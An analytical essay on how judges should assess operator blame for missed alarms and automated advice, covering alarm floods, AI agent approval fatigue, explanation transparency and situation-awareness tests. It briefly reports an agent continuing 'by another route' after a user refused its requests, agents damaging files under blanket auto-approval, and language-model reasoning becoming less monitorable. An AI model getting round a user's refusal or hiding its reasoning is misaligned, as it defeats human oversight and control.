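In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When few alarms were true, they ignored many of them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In the second, participants could check, and they ignored far fewer. This was still the case in the third experiment, where checking took more work. In the fourth, the experimenters increased the workload of the other task, and participants went back to ignoring alarms.

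If comparable people check doubtful alarms when they can, an operator who had a thermometer one screen away and time to check it cannot easily blame the cry-wolf effect. The effect is a much better explanation for an operator who had no second instrument or was fully occupied with something else. But even the worst alarm in these experiments was true twice as often as the valve alarm, and the participants knew they were in an experiment about alarms or something like it, while a real operator may go weeks without a true alarm.

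People also differ in how they respond to alarms. In an experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995), just under 10% of participants settled on an all-or-nothing strategy, ignoring every alarm when 25% were true or following every alarm when 75% were. Many people instead respond at roughly the rate at which alarms are true, which is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot check them. If 70% of alarms are true and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, an operator who follows every alarm responds correctly 70% of the time, but one who follows a random 70% of them responds correctly only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

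### How reliable an aid must be to help

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that people did better with an imperfect aid than without one if it was more than about 70% reliable, and worse if it was less reliable than that. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results.

The 70% figure measures how often an aid is right overall, including when it is silent, so it is a poor legal or moral threshold for excusing operators who ignored a less reliable alarm. By this measure the valve alarm is 98% reliable, though only 4.7% of its alarms are true. A disconnected alarm, which never sounds, would be 99.9% reliable, because the valve fails in only one of every thousand hours. Overall reliability is a reasonable measure in laboratories, where faults are common, but a bad one when faults are rare.

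Schuler avoided this problem in a newer analysis of 22 studies by treating alarms and silences separately. For every 10-point rise in the share of true alarms, blind compliance rose by about 7 percentage points and checking fell by about 5. People are more likely to check an alarm than to follow it blindly until about 70% of alarms are true. For silences, the switch comes near 60%. Schuler concludes that people generally check when they should, but the data on checking alarms come from only three articles, and the data on checking silences from two.

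There is evidence that people are less sensible than this. Wickens and Colcombe warn that people may keep depending on an aid even after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, when they would do better to ignore it. Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) had participants classify vessels with an aid that was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and found that they adjusted to it slowly and used it too little at first.

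An operator's trust in an alarm may thus lag behind changes in the alarm's performance. If engineers repaired a notoriously bad alarm a week before the accident, the operator may still have been treating it as unreliable. Whether that was reasonable depends largely on whether anyone had told the operator about the repair. In one experiment that Schuler reports, people who knew what share of an aid's warnings were true relied on it more appropriately than people who didn't.

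### Alarm floods

The valve alarm sounds about once every 48 hours, which is no burden by itself, but a plant with 500 such alarms would have about ten an hour, almost all of them false. During a real upset, such as the one at Three Mile Island, many more may sound at once because one fault sets off others.

Two documents set the usual limits for this. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which published a fourth edition in 2024, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the benchmarks from earlier editions:

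| For each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, since a high-priority alarm does not stand out if most alarms are high-priority.

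Real plants have far exceeded these limits. EEMUA's recommended average comes to 144 alarms a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The peak in power generation was 350 alarms in ten minutes, or one every 1.7 seconds, which is faster than any operator can read them.

The limits are guidelines for designers and managers, so exceeding them does not automatically excuse an operator, but they help show what was attainable. If 30 alarms sound in the valve case between 10:01 and 10:06, the operator has ten seconds for each, and checking the thermometer for the valve alarm would take as long as the operator has for six. A judge who says that the operator should have checked the thermometer must explain how the operator could have known to choose the valve alarm, perhaps from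 its priority, its position on the panel or their training.

Removing alarms can also weaken situation awareness. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that companies struggle to avoid this when meeting EEMUA's limits, which can mean cutting alarms to about a tenth. If the plant had removed the valve alarm to reduce the load, the operator could hardly be blamed for not hearing it, but whoever removed it might have to explain why.

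According to *Control systems*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred if the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good. A company that relied on a one-in-ten failure rate when it designed the plant cannot fairly treat a single failure as proof of negligence.

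### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff had faced "a barrage of alarms for five hours" beforehand.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several problems besides the alarms. The control system indicated that a control valve was open when it was shut, much like the misleading lamp in our invented plant. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE also found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

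The last finding may partly be a criticism of the operators. They could not have worked out what each alarm meant, and the false valve indication would have misled anyone who trusted it. But five hours of alarms is evidence that something is badly wrong, even to an operator who doesn't know what. An operator can decide to shut down without a diagnosis, and five hours leaves much more time for that decision than the five minutes in the valve case.

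Whether the operators are to blame for not shutting down depends on what they had been taught to do in a prolonged upset and what they expected to happen if they stopped production. If the company had given them a rule such as "shut down if you cannot explain the alarms within 20 minutes", they could have followed it without knowing the cause. Without such a rule, a judge would have to show that competent operators would have decided to shut down on their own.

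### Approval requests from AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem with approval requests. An agent that requests approval for every command, dangerous or not, is like an alarm that sounds every hour whatever the valve is doing. The request alone gives the user no reason to think this command is riskier than the last one, so any warning has to come from the request's contents.

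*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, some by turning on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything without asking. Without automatic approval, they would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, including some of the same 80, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The sample includes only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often approval requests prevent harm.

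These two groups should be judged differently. A user who approved an uninformative request could not have learned about the danger from it, although they could have opened the script. If a user turned on YOLO mode, a judge can trace the harm to that earlier choice, provided some such harm was foreseeable. How much blame the choice deserves depends on the available alternatives. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant requests was often an automated reviewer that gave users little or no control.

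Researchers call the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard it as a core weakness of human approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to pursue their own goals with the agent while judging whether each step is safe. This resembles the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which a heavier second task led people to ignore alarms.

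However, a long run of approvals does not show that the operator trusted the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. Automatic approval does not always mean inattention, either. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be watching the work instead of the requests.

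Reading every request carefully might still not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless the agent put confidential data in it three steps earlier. A user who sees only the request to send the file knows about the action but can't tell whether it is harmful.

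### Four questions about an alert

HSE's principles for alarm design are that an alarm should "alert, inform and guide" the operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time to carry it out. A judge can turn these into questions about a particular alert, whether it was a siren or a request on a screen:

1. Could the operator perceive it? An alarm on an unattended panel fails here, and so does a request that the software approved automatically.
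2. Could the operator distinguish it from the others? This depends on how many were active, how they were ranked, and whether two different faults produced the same sound or message.
3. Was it believable given its record? The judge needs the share of past alarms that were true, what this operator had experienced of them, and whether there was a way to check.
4. Was it specific about what to do? "Valve fault" leaves the operator to work out a response, while "check outlet temperature; if high, close backup valve" supplies one.

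Suppose the valve alarm sounds at 10:01 on the main panel with that last message, and nothing else is active. The alarm easily passes the first two questions, and its message passes the fourth. It also passes the third, even though it may have been false 20 of the last 21 times. To follow the message, the operator only has to believe that a minute's check is worthwhile, not that the valve is stuck, and a 4.7% chance of serious damage justifies the check. The same alarm with the message "close backup valve" would fail the third question, because its record does not justify an action that would usually cause damage.

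If 29 other alarms of the same priority were sounding, the valve alarm probably fails the second question, and the judge should not count it as a warning about the valve. Together, the alarms may still have warned the operator that the plant was in trouble, which matters if the operator had a safe way to shut everything down.

If an alert passes all four questions, a competent operator could have learned what it was for, but this operator may not have. Even pressing the button to acknowledge an alarm does not prove that the operator understood it, because the same button silences the buzzer.

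## Judging whether explanations informed the operator

Many automated systems display alerts, recommendations and the reasons for what they do. After an accident, those reasons can count against the operator, who seems to have had every chance to see that the system's reasoning was wrong. That is sometimes fair, but an explanation can also make operators feel well informed, and later appear so to others, without helping them understand the fault.

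Suppose the plant in the relief-valve case has an adviser, a program that recommends what to do after each pressure release. At 10:01 it displays "Leave the backup valve open", which is bad advice because the relief valve is stuck. If the message also includes "Reason: shut command sent 10:00", an operator who knows what the lamp means can see that the adviser has no better evidence than the lamp. With only "Confidence: high" added instead, the operator learns nothing about the relief valve and has another reason not to check it.

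### What a system can explain

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort what a system can show its operator into three levels modelled on Endsley's. They call the system an agent and consider its interface transparent to the extent that it lets the operator understand the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning.

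- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects: the likely results, the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

These levels describe what is on the screen, whereas Endsley's describe what the operator has grasped. An interface can show one level without another, and Chen and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. A screenshot showing all three levels is therefore evidence that the information was available, but not that the operator was aware of it.

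In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) match explanations to what the user needs to know. Perception requires knowing what the AI system did or decided. Comprehension requires knowing why, and how the decision served the system's goals. Projection requires knowing what the system will do next, or what it would have done in different circumstances.

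This approach is more useful to a judge, because a thorough explanation can still omit the one thing the operator needed. The last kind of explanation is especially revealing. If the adviser displayed "Advice would be the same at any outlet temperature", the operator would know that it was not using the thermometer reading.

Both frameworks mainly concern the system's behaviour, but the operator in the valve case had to know something about the plant. An operator could understand the adviser perfectly and still not know whether the relief valve had shut.

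### Effects on awareness and workload

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. Nine measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no difference, sometimes within the same study.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports one of the clearer improvements, from an experiment with a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through one of four versions of its display. The first version showed the robot's state and goals, the second added the main reason for its actions, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

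Participants better anticipated what would happen to the robot when the display showed predictions. They also understood the robot's reasons better than with the second version, even though that version already showed the main reason. The effect on understanding was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Adding the uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload stayed the same throughout.

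Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues summarise, come closest to the valve case. When the interface showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it was controlling, operators felt less burdened, responded faster to upsets and detected more process deviations. In one experiment, operators rated their awareness higher when messages gave both what had failed and why, but not when messages gave only what had failed.

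In another of these experiments, an automated agent ran the whole plant during start-up, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The displays did not improve the operators' awareness, and with them the operators detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often. They may have been watching the agent instead of the plant. A judge should therefore ask where an explanation appeared as well as what it contained. A reason printed beside the outlet temperature could draw attention to that reading, but might distract from it if shown on a third screen.

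Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display longer, and in the other they had more text to read. So few cases make it hard to argue that explanations generally overload people, although an operator with thirty alarms sounding may have no time to read even a short one.

These results need caution because 12 of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the job, typically students, and one had only ten participants. Results can also depend on how awareness is measured. One study found a benefit when it tested what people knew about the situation, but not when it asked them to rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. An operator's testimony that "I understood what the system was doing" is also a self-rating, so it is weak evidence of what they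 understood.

### Trust and the detection of wrong advice

The experiment that did most to promote transparent displays, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency: the plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, and the plan with the agent's reasoning, predictions and uncertainty.

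The agent's recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants performed better as transparency increased, without working harder or taking longer. They were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones at the highest level of transparency. A replication by Stowers and colleagues also found the best performance at the highest level, but participants took longer to respond.

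The agent was wrong because outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report, counted against its plan. Explanations are well suited to exposing this kind of mistake because people can compare the agent's reasons with what they know themselves. They are less likely to help an operator who has no information the system lacks.

Participants also trusted the agent more as transparency increased, though it was wrong equally often at every level. Chen and colleagues had warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency. They wanted people to trust a system as much as its reliability deserved, so a transparent display should reduce trust in an unreliable system. More trust did no harm in this experiment because people also became better at rejecting bad plans, but that improvement does not always accompany greater trust.

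In one experiment, a simulated agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. One group received only the recommendation, a second also received the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third received the reason and the age of the information, such as "1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, those who received only the reason chose routes better and were less inclined to follow the agent uncritically. Adding the age of the information removed the benefit, perhaps because people weren't sure how to interpret it. The groups that received no reason, or the reason with the age of the information, performed worse but reported more trust in the agent.

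In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation that helps one operator might therefore make another less careful.

Overall accuracy can also hide how many errors people catch. In a hypothetical example, an adviser is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a manufacturer compares two versions of its display.

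| | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted (out of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Bad advice rejected (out of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 75 | 84 |

The manufacturer could truthfully claim that the full explanation improves decisions by nine percentage points, but operators miss ten of the 25 errors with either version. Only the second row is relevant to whether an operator should have caught a bad recommendation.

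Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that, in two earlier studies, fuller explanations made people more inclined to agree with an adviser and helped them more in accepting good advice than in rejecting bad advice. They also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given fuller explanations rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling it from the good.

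In one experiment, 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions with help from an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the adviser had made its calculations and how conditions such as terrain would affect each plan. With this information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less burdened.

About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This made no overall difference. When the adviser was less confident, students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice. An operator who ignored a "somewhat confident" label might have missed a reason to check, but could not have identified the error from the label alone.

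### Findings since 2025

More recent work has tried to identify which explanations help. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested a program that advised people how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the program took safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation into account. The program recommended the wrong direction in four of the 32 situations that required a turn. Participants in an earlier experiment had followed the program's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. The students followed it more often than those participants and kept a safer distance from the other ship.

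This suggests that an explanation during training can be useful long before anything goes wrong. But the program had also been changed to consider the rules of navigation, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. The improvement also came from following a mostly reliable program more often, which is different from noticing when it was wrong. In a second experiment, displaying the program's confidence did not help, in line with the results of Tatasciore and colleagues.

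Pharmer and colleagues also found only a weak relation between how much people said they trusted the program and how often they followed it. A judge therefore cannot infer that an operator followed a system blindly on a particular occasion just because they trusted it.

The benefit of fuller explanations does not seem large. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) takes an effect size of 0.43, small to medium by the usual convention, from its research group's earlier experiments on the accuracy of automation use. An effect of that size is worthwhile to a designer, but many people who saw the fuller explanation still made the wrong decision, and their mistakes are not obviously negligent.

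The advisers in these experiments were specialised programs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to grade student tests, and asked four groups of three experts to oversee it. The experts had 20 minutes to check the grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know how the system reached its decisions and what it was good and bad at, so that they could focus on the answers it was likely to get wrong. The workshops did not test whether this information would have helped them catch more errors, but they illustrate how someone could sign off a grade without having had time to judge it.

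### Whether responsibility requires an explanation

Some philosophers argue that the person supervising an AI system often needs an explanation in order to be responsible for decisions based on its advice. Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith made this case in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with a focus on what happens when the person and the system disagree. Applied to the valve case, their argument goes roughly like this:

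1. The operator thinks the backup valve should be closed, and the adviser recommends leaving it open.
2. The adviser may have detected something that the operator missed, or it may have made a mistake. A bare recommendation looks the same either way.
3. The operator therefore can't tell whether to follow the adviser or their own judgment, and does not meet the epistemic condition for either choice.
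4. If the adviser gave its reasons, the operator could weigh them against their own.

The explanation they have in mind gives reasons for the recommendation, much as a colleague would, rather than a technical account of how the program works. It only has to be available, so an operator who ignores a good explanation on the screen cannot use the lack of one as an excuse.

Step 3 seems too strong as a general rule. The operator could settle the disagreement by reading the thermometer. They could also rely on the adviser's record if the adviser had been right in 990 of the last 1,000 disagreements, just as people rely on thermometers without knowing how they work. Sterz and colleagues claim only that explanations are one way to improve an overseer's epistemic access, which fits the valve case better. The stronger argument works best for a new system with no record and no independent way to check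 it. Even then, an operator who knew they could not evaluate the advice might be to blame for following it if there was a safer option.

Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that explanations also matter for the people affected by a decision, because they can demand reasons from whoever used the AI system. A student who gets a poor grade from an automated system can ask the lecturer why, and the lecturer can't answer properly without some account of the decision.

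These two arguments require the explanation at different times. A report from the grading system a week later might let the lecturer answer the student, but it could not have helped the lecturer correct the grade before it went out. Likewise, an operator may be able to explain an accident to an inquiry because they have since read the adviser's full output. The inquiry should not count what they learned afterwards as knowledge they had at 10:06.

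### Unfaithful and unreadable explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what led the system to its output. An explanation can be true about the world without being faithful. Suppose the adviser always bases its advice on the shut command alone but displays "Outlet temperature normal" after every release. On most days the temperature is normal, so the statement is true, but it is never the reason for the advice. On the day the relief valve sticks, the statement is also false, and it discourages the operator from making the one check that would reveal the leak.

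Such an explanation carries no information about whether the advice is right. Suppose the adviser is right 75% of the time, and its explanation looks convincing in 90% of cases whether the advice is good or bad. After reading a convincing explanation, the operator should still put the chance that the advice is right at 75%. If bad advice came with a convincing explanation only 30% of the time, the chance would rise to

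(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30) = 0.90

and an unconvincing explanation would lower it to 30%. An operator can learn from an explanation only if bad advice tends to produce a different one. A judge should therefore look at explanations from cases where the system was wrong, including cases where no harm followed.

Designers of a laboratory adviser can write its explanations to match its calculations, so experiments like those with RoboLeader show little about what happens when the two differ. People supervising language models often rely on the model's own written reasoning. In *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become less monitorable. A supervisor may therefore have no way to tell a faithful account from one that is only plausible. If so, believing an unfaithful account is usually a reasonable mistake, unless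 other evidence contradicted it.

A faithful explanation can still be too hard for the operator to understand in the time available. The adviser might list the weight it gave to each of 200 sensors. An engineer might work out from that list in an afternoon that the adviser had ignored the thermometer, but the operator has only five minutes. The list adds to the available information, but it adds to attainable awareness only if a competent operator could have understood it in that time.

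### Three questions about an explanation

An explanation may support a finding that the operator knew, or could have known, about the fault. To decide whether it does, a judge can ask whether the explanation was true, whether it was about this fault, and whether it could have changed what the operator did. The table applies these questions to messages the adviser might have displayed.

| Time and message | Was it true? | Was it about this fault? | Could it have prevented the damage? |
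|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01, "Relief valve shut: outlet temperature normal" | No | Yes | No, it discouraged the operator from checking |
| 10:01, "Relief valve assumed shut: command sent, position not measured" | Yes | Yes | Yes, it gave the operator a reason to read the thermometer |
| 10:01, "Advice takes account of commands and pressure" | Yes | Only indirectly | Perhaps, if training had taught operators what the omission of temperature meant |
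| 10:08, "Relief valve open: outlet temperature high since 10:01" | Yes | Yes | No, closing the backup valve could prevent the damage only until 10:06 |

An explanation should count as "true" only if it is accurate about the adviser's reason as well as the plant. The second message would fail if the adviser had based its advice on something other than the reason it gave, though the message might still have prompted a useful check.

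Answering the third question requires comparing what the operator did with what they would have done without the explanation. If the operator was already about to read the thermometer, the second message made no difference. If they were busy with a more urgent alarm, the message could have made a difference only if a competent operator would have stopped to read it.

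## Measuring what competent operators notice and understand

An alarm or explanation counts against an operator only if a competent operator could have learned something from it in the time available. It is better to test this than to rely, as judges often do, on their own or an expert witness's sense of how the job is done. A plant could put other qualified operators in a simulator with the same displays and alarms, give them the same five minutes, and count how many realise that the relief valve is stuck open.

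Whoever picks these operators should do so before seeing how they perform, using criteria such as a current licence and a normal work record. Otherwise "competent" may come to mean "noticed the leak", which would make it true by definition that every competent operator noticed it. The test conditions also have to match those of the incident, including the time of night.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which pools 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 tools for measuring what people notice. Some test what people know, while others record only what people think they know or where they looked.

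### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley devised. It works like this:

1. Analysts list what operators need to know, using the goal-directed task analysis described earlier, and turn each item into a question.
2. Operators run the simulator until it stops at a moment they cannot predict, and the screens go blank.
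3. The operators answer a selection of the questions from memory.
4. Researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulated plant, and the simulation resumes.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a test of this kind with 31 people flying a simulated aircraft (this Endsley is Tristan, not Mica). The simulation stopped about every two minutes, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, from a bank of 91. They might have to say whether a fuel pump was on (level 1), whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling (level 2), or whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds (level 3).

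Suppose 20 operators go through the valve scenario and the simulator stops at 10:04. The table gives six questions, one operator's answers, and the share of the group that answered each question correctly.

| Question | Level | Correct answer | Operator's answer | Points | Share of group correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the outlet temperature above its limit? | 1 | Yes | No | 0 | 40% |
| Is the backup valve open? | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 95% |
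| Has the relief valve shut? | 2 | No | Yes | 0 | 20% |
| Is the pressure normal for this stage? | 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 90% |
| Will the plant be damaged by 10:20 if nobody acts? | 3 | Yes | No | 0 | 15% |
| Will the pressure rise again within five minutes? | 3 | No | No | 1 | 80% |

The operator scores 3 out of 6, which is what someone would get on average by tossing a coin. Saner (2009) and colleagues warn that many scoring methods inflate awareness because they take too little account of what people get wrong. Smith and colleagues adjust for difficulty by subtracting, for each question, the share of participants who got it right. Here that gives

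3 − (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.90 + 0.15 + 0.80) = −0.40

so this operator did slightly worse than the group's average of 3.40.

The question about the relief valve should matter more to a judge than either total. Only 4 of the 20 operators answered it correctly, when guessing would have produced about ten, so something, presumably the lamp, had convinced most of them that the valve was shut. Eight operators knew that the temperature was high, so at least four of them saw the reading and did not conclude that the valve was open. This suggests a gap in the training as well as in the display.

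Of the 38 tools, SAGAT has the best evidence. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, it detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Both figures come from a meta-analysis by Mica Endsley herself and are based on the assumption that the expected differences were real. The evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results is much weaker. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, against a common minimum of 0.70.

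The technique can also alert operators to the cue being tested. Once they have been asked about the outlet temperature, they know that somebody thinks it is important and may watch it from then on, so only their answers the first time they are asked are good evidence of what they would have noticed unprompted. Blanking the screens might also penalise people who forget a reading because they can normally look at it again, although Endsley's meta-analysis found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory.

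### Asking during the task, and asking for self-ratings

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks one question at a time while the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The researcher records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. Participants can put off a question until they have a free moment.

An operator who correctly answers "Has the relief valve shut?" after 40 seconds may have opened the second screen to find out, rather than already knowing. This is a flaw for many purposes, but it helps a judge assess attainable awareness, because it shows that a qualified operator who thinks to ask the question can answer it in 40 seconds. It doesn't show that anybody would have thought to ask. SPAM is also less sensitive than SAGAT, detecting expected differences in 64% of studies, and it interferes more with the work. Its questions harmed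 performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that looked for such an effect in SAGAT found one.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) simply asks people afterwards how aware they were. They rate the demand the situation made on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had for it (S) and their understanding (U). The usual overall score is

U − (D − S)

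so someone who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 gets 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If the same person does an easier task and rates demand at 3, the score doubles to 6, although their understanding has not changed.

Most studies find no significant correlation between SART and tests whose questions have right answers. Self-ratings partly reflect confidence, as the experiments on explanations suggested. They also vary with workload and results. People who did well tend to conclude that they knew what was going on, and for the same reason an operator who has just been through an accident is likely to underrate what they knew. An operator's statement that they had completely lost the picture is therefore not much better as evidence than a claim that they knew exactly what was happening.

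Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, avoided some of these problems by analysing the three ratings separately. Eighteen postgraduates and researchers monitored either a self-driving car, with eight other vehicles that might converge on it, or a drone, with 14 others at three heights. They rated their awareness lower with the drone. They also rated demand higher and understanding lower, but rated the attention they had to give about the same. This suggests that the drone scene was harder to understand, not that people made less effort when watching it.

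The same experiment shows how hard self-ratings are to use in a case. Participants wore a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of a hazard. They rated their awareness higher with the vest alone, when the screens were switched off, than with the screens alone. The vest may have given them more information about hazards, but it could not indicate the colour of a traffic light, and a high rating would not show that they lacked this information.

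### Eye tracking and physiological prediction

Eye trackers record where people look, continuously and without the need to question them. An operator who never looked at the thermometer almost certainly didn't read it, but one who did look may not have taken in the number. Eye tracking at best measures perception, not comprehension or projection. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation.

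Smith and colleagues also tried to predict their question scores from six kinds of sensor data, including eye tracking, brain activity, heart rate and breathing. They report how much of the variation in scores their models predicted in data held back for testing, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Awareness | One model using all sensors | Separate models for each sensor, combined |
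|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Level 2, comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Level 3, projection | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 |

None of the 50 models that Smith and colleagues trained on shuffled scores did as well, so the sensors were picking up a real signal. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough for practical use yet. They would be even less useful to a court, because each score was an average over three neighbouring trials and cannot show what an operator knew at a specific time, such as 10:04, let alone whether they knew about a particular valve. The models were also trained on other data from the same people, which an investigator will seldom have for the operator in question.

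### What happens when people watch instead of doing

A test with comparable operators must also reproduce what the operator being judged was doing beforehand. An operator who has watched automation for three hours may notice less than one who has spent that time running the plant by hand, an effect known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task. Some made every decision themselves, some shared the decisions with a program, and some let the program decide. When the program failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to make decisions on their own. Their answers to SAGAT questions showed that they had perceived as much as the others but understood less. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passively receiving information was probably the cause, since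 people who shared the decisions lost less understanding.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but it reduced people's awareness and made them cope worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, as the adviser does when it recommends leaving the backup valve open. The analysis summarised results by whether they were statistically significant, so it is better evidence that people lose awareness than of how much they lose.

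Jamieson and Skraaning, whose experiments with nuclear operators were described earlier, reported process-control data that did not show this trade-off. In a response to the researcher David Kaber, they argue that really complex systems are essentially unpredictable, and that simple laboratory tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in them. They would prefer to derive design principles from observations of complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied in 2020 that the process-control experiment was not a fair test because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed awareness badly and may have had too few operators to detect the effect.

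This dispute is unresolved, and a plant operator's case is closer to Jamieson and Skraaning's setting than to a student's navigation task. A judge therefore shouldn't assume that an operator had lost awareness just because the automation was running. But it would also be wrong to compare that operator with people who had been working by hand. The safest comparison is with operators who have supervised the same automation for the same length of time, which makes the dispute unimportant to the case.

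### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest demonstration that looking is not enough. On a Swedish test track, Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another car. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead. The automated car did not respond, so the drivers had to brake or steer.

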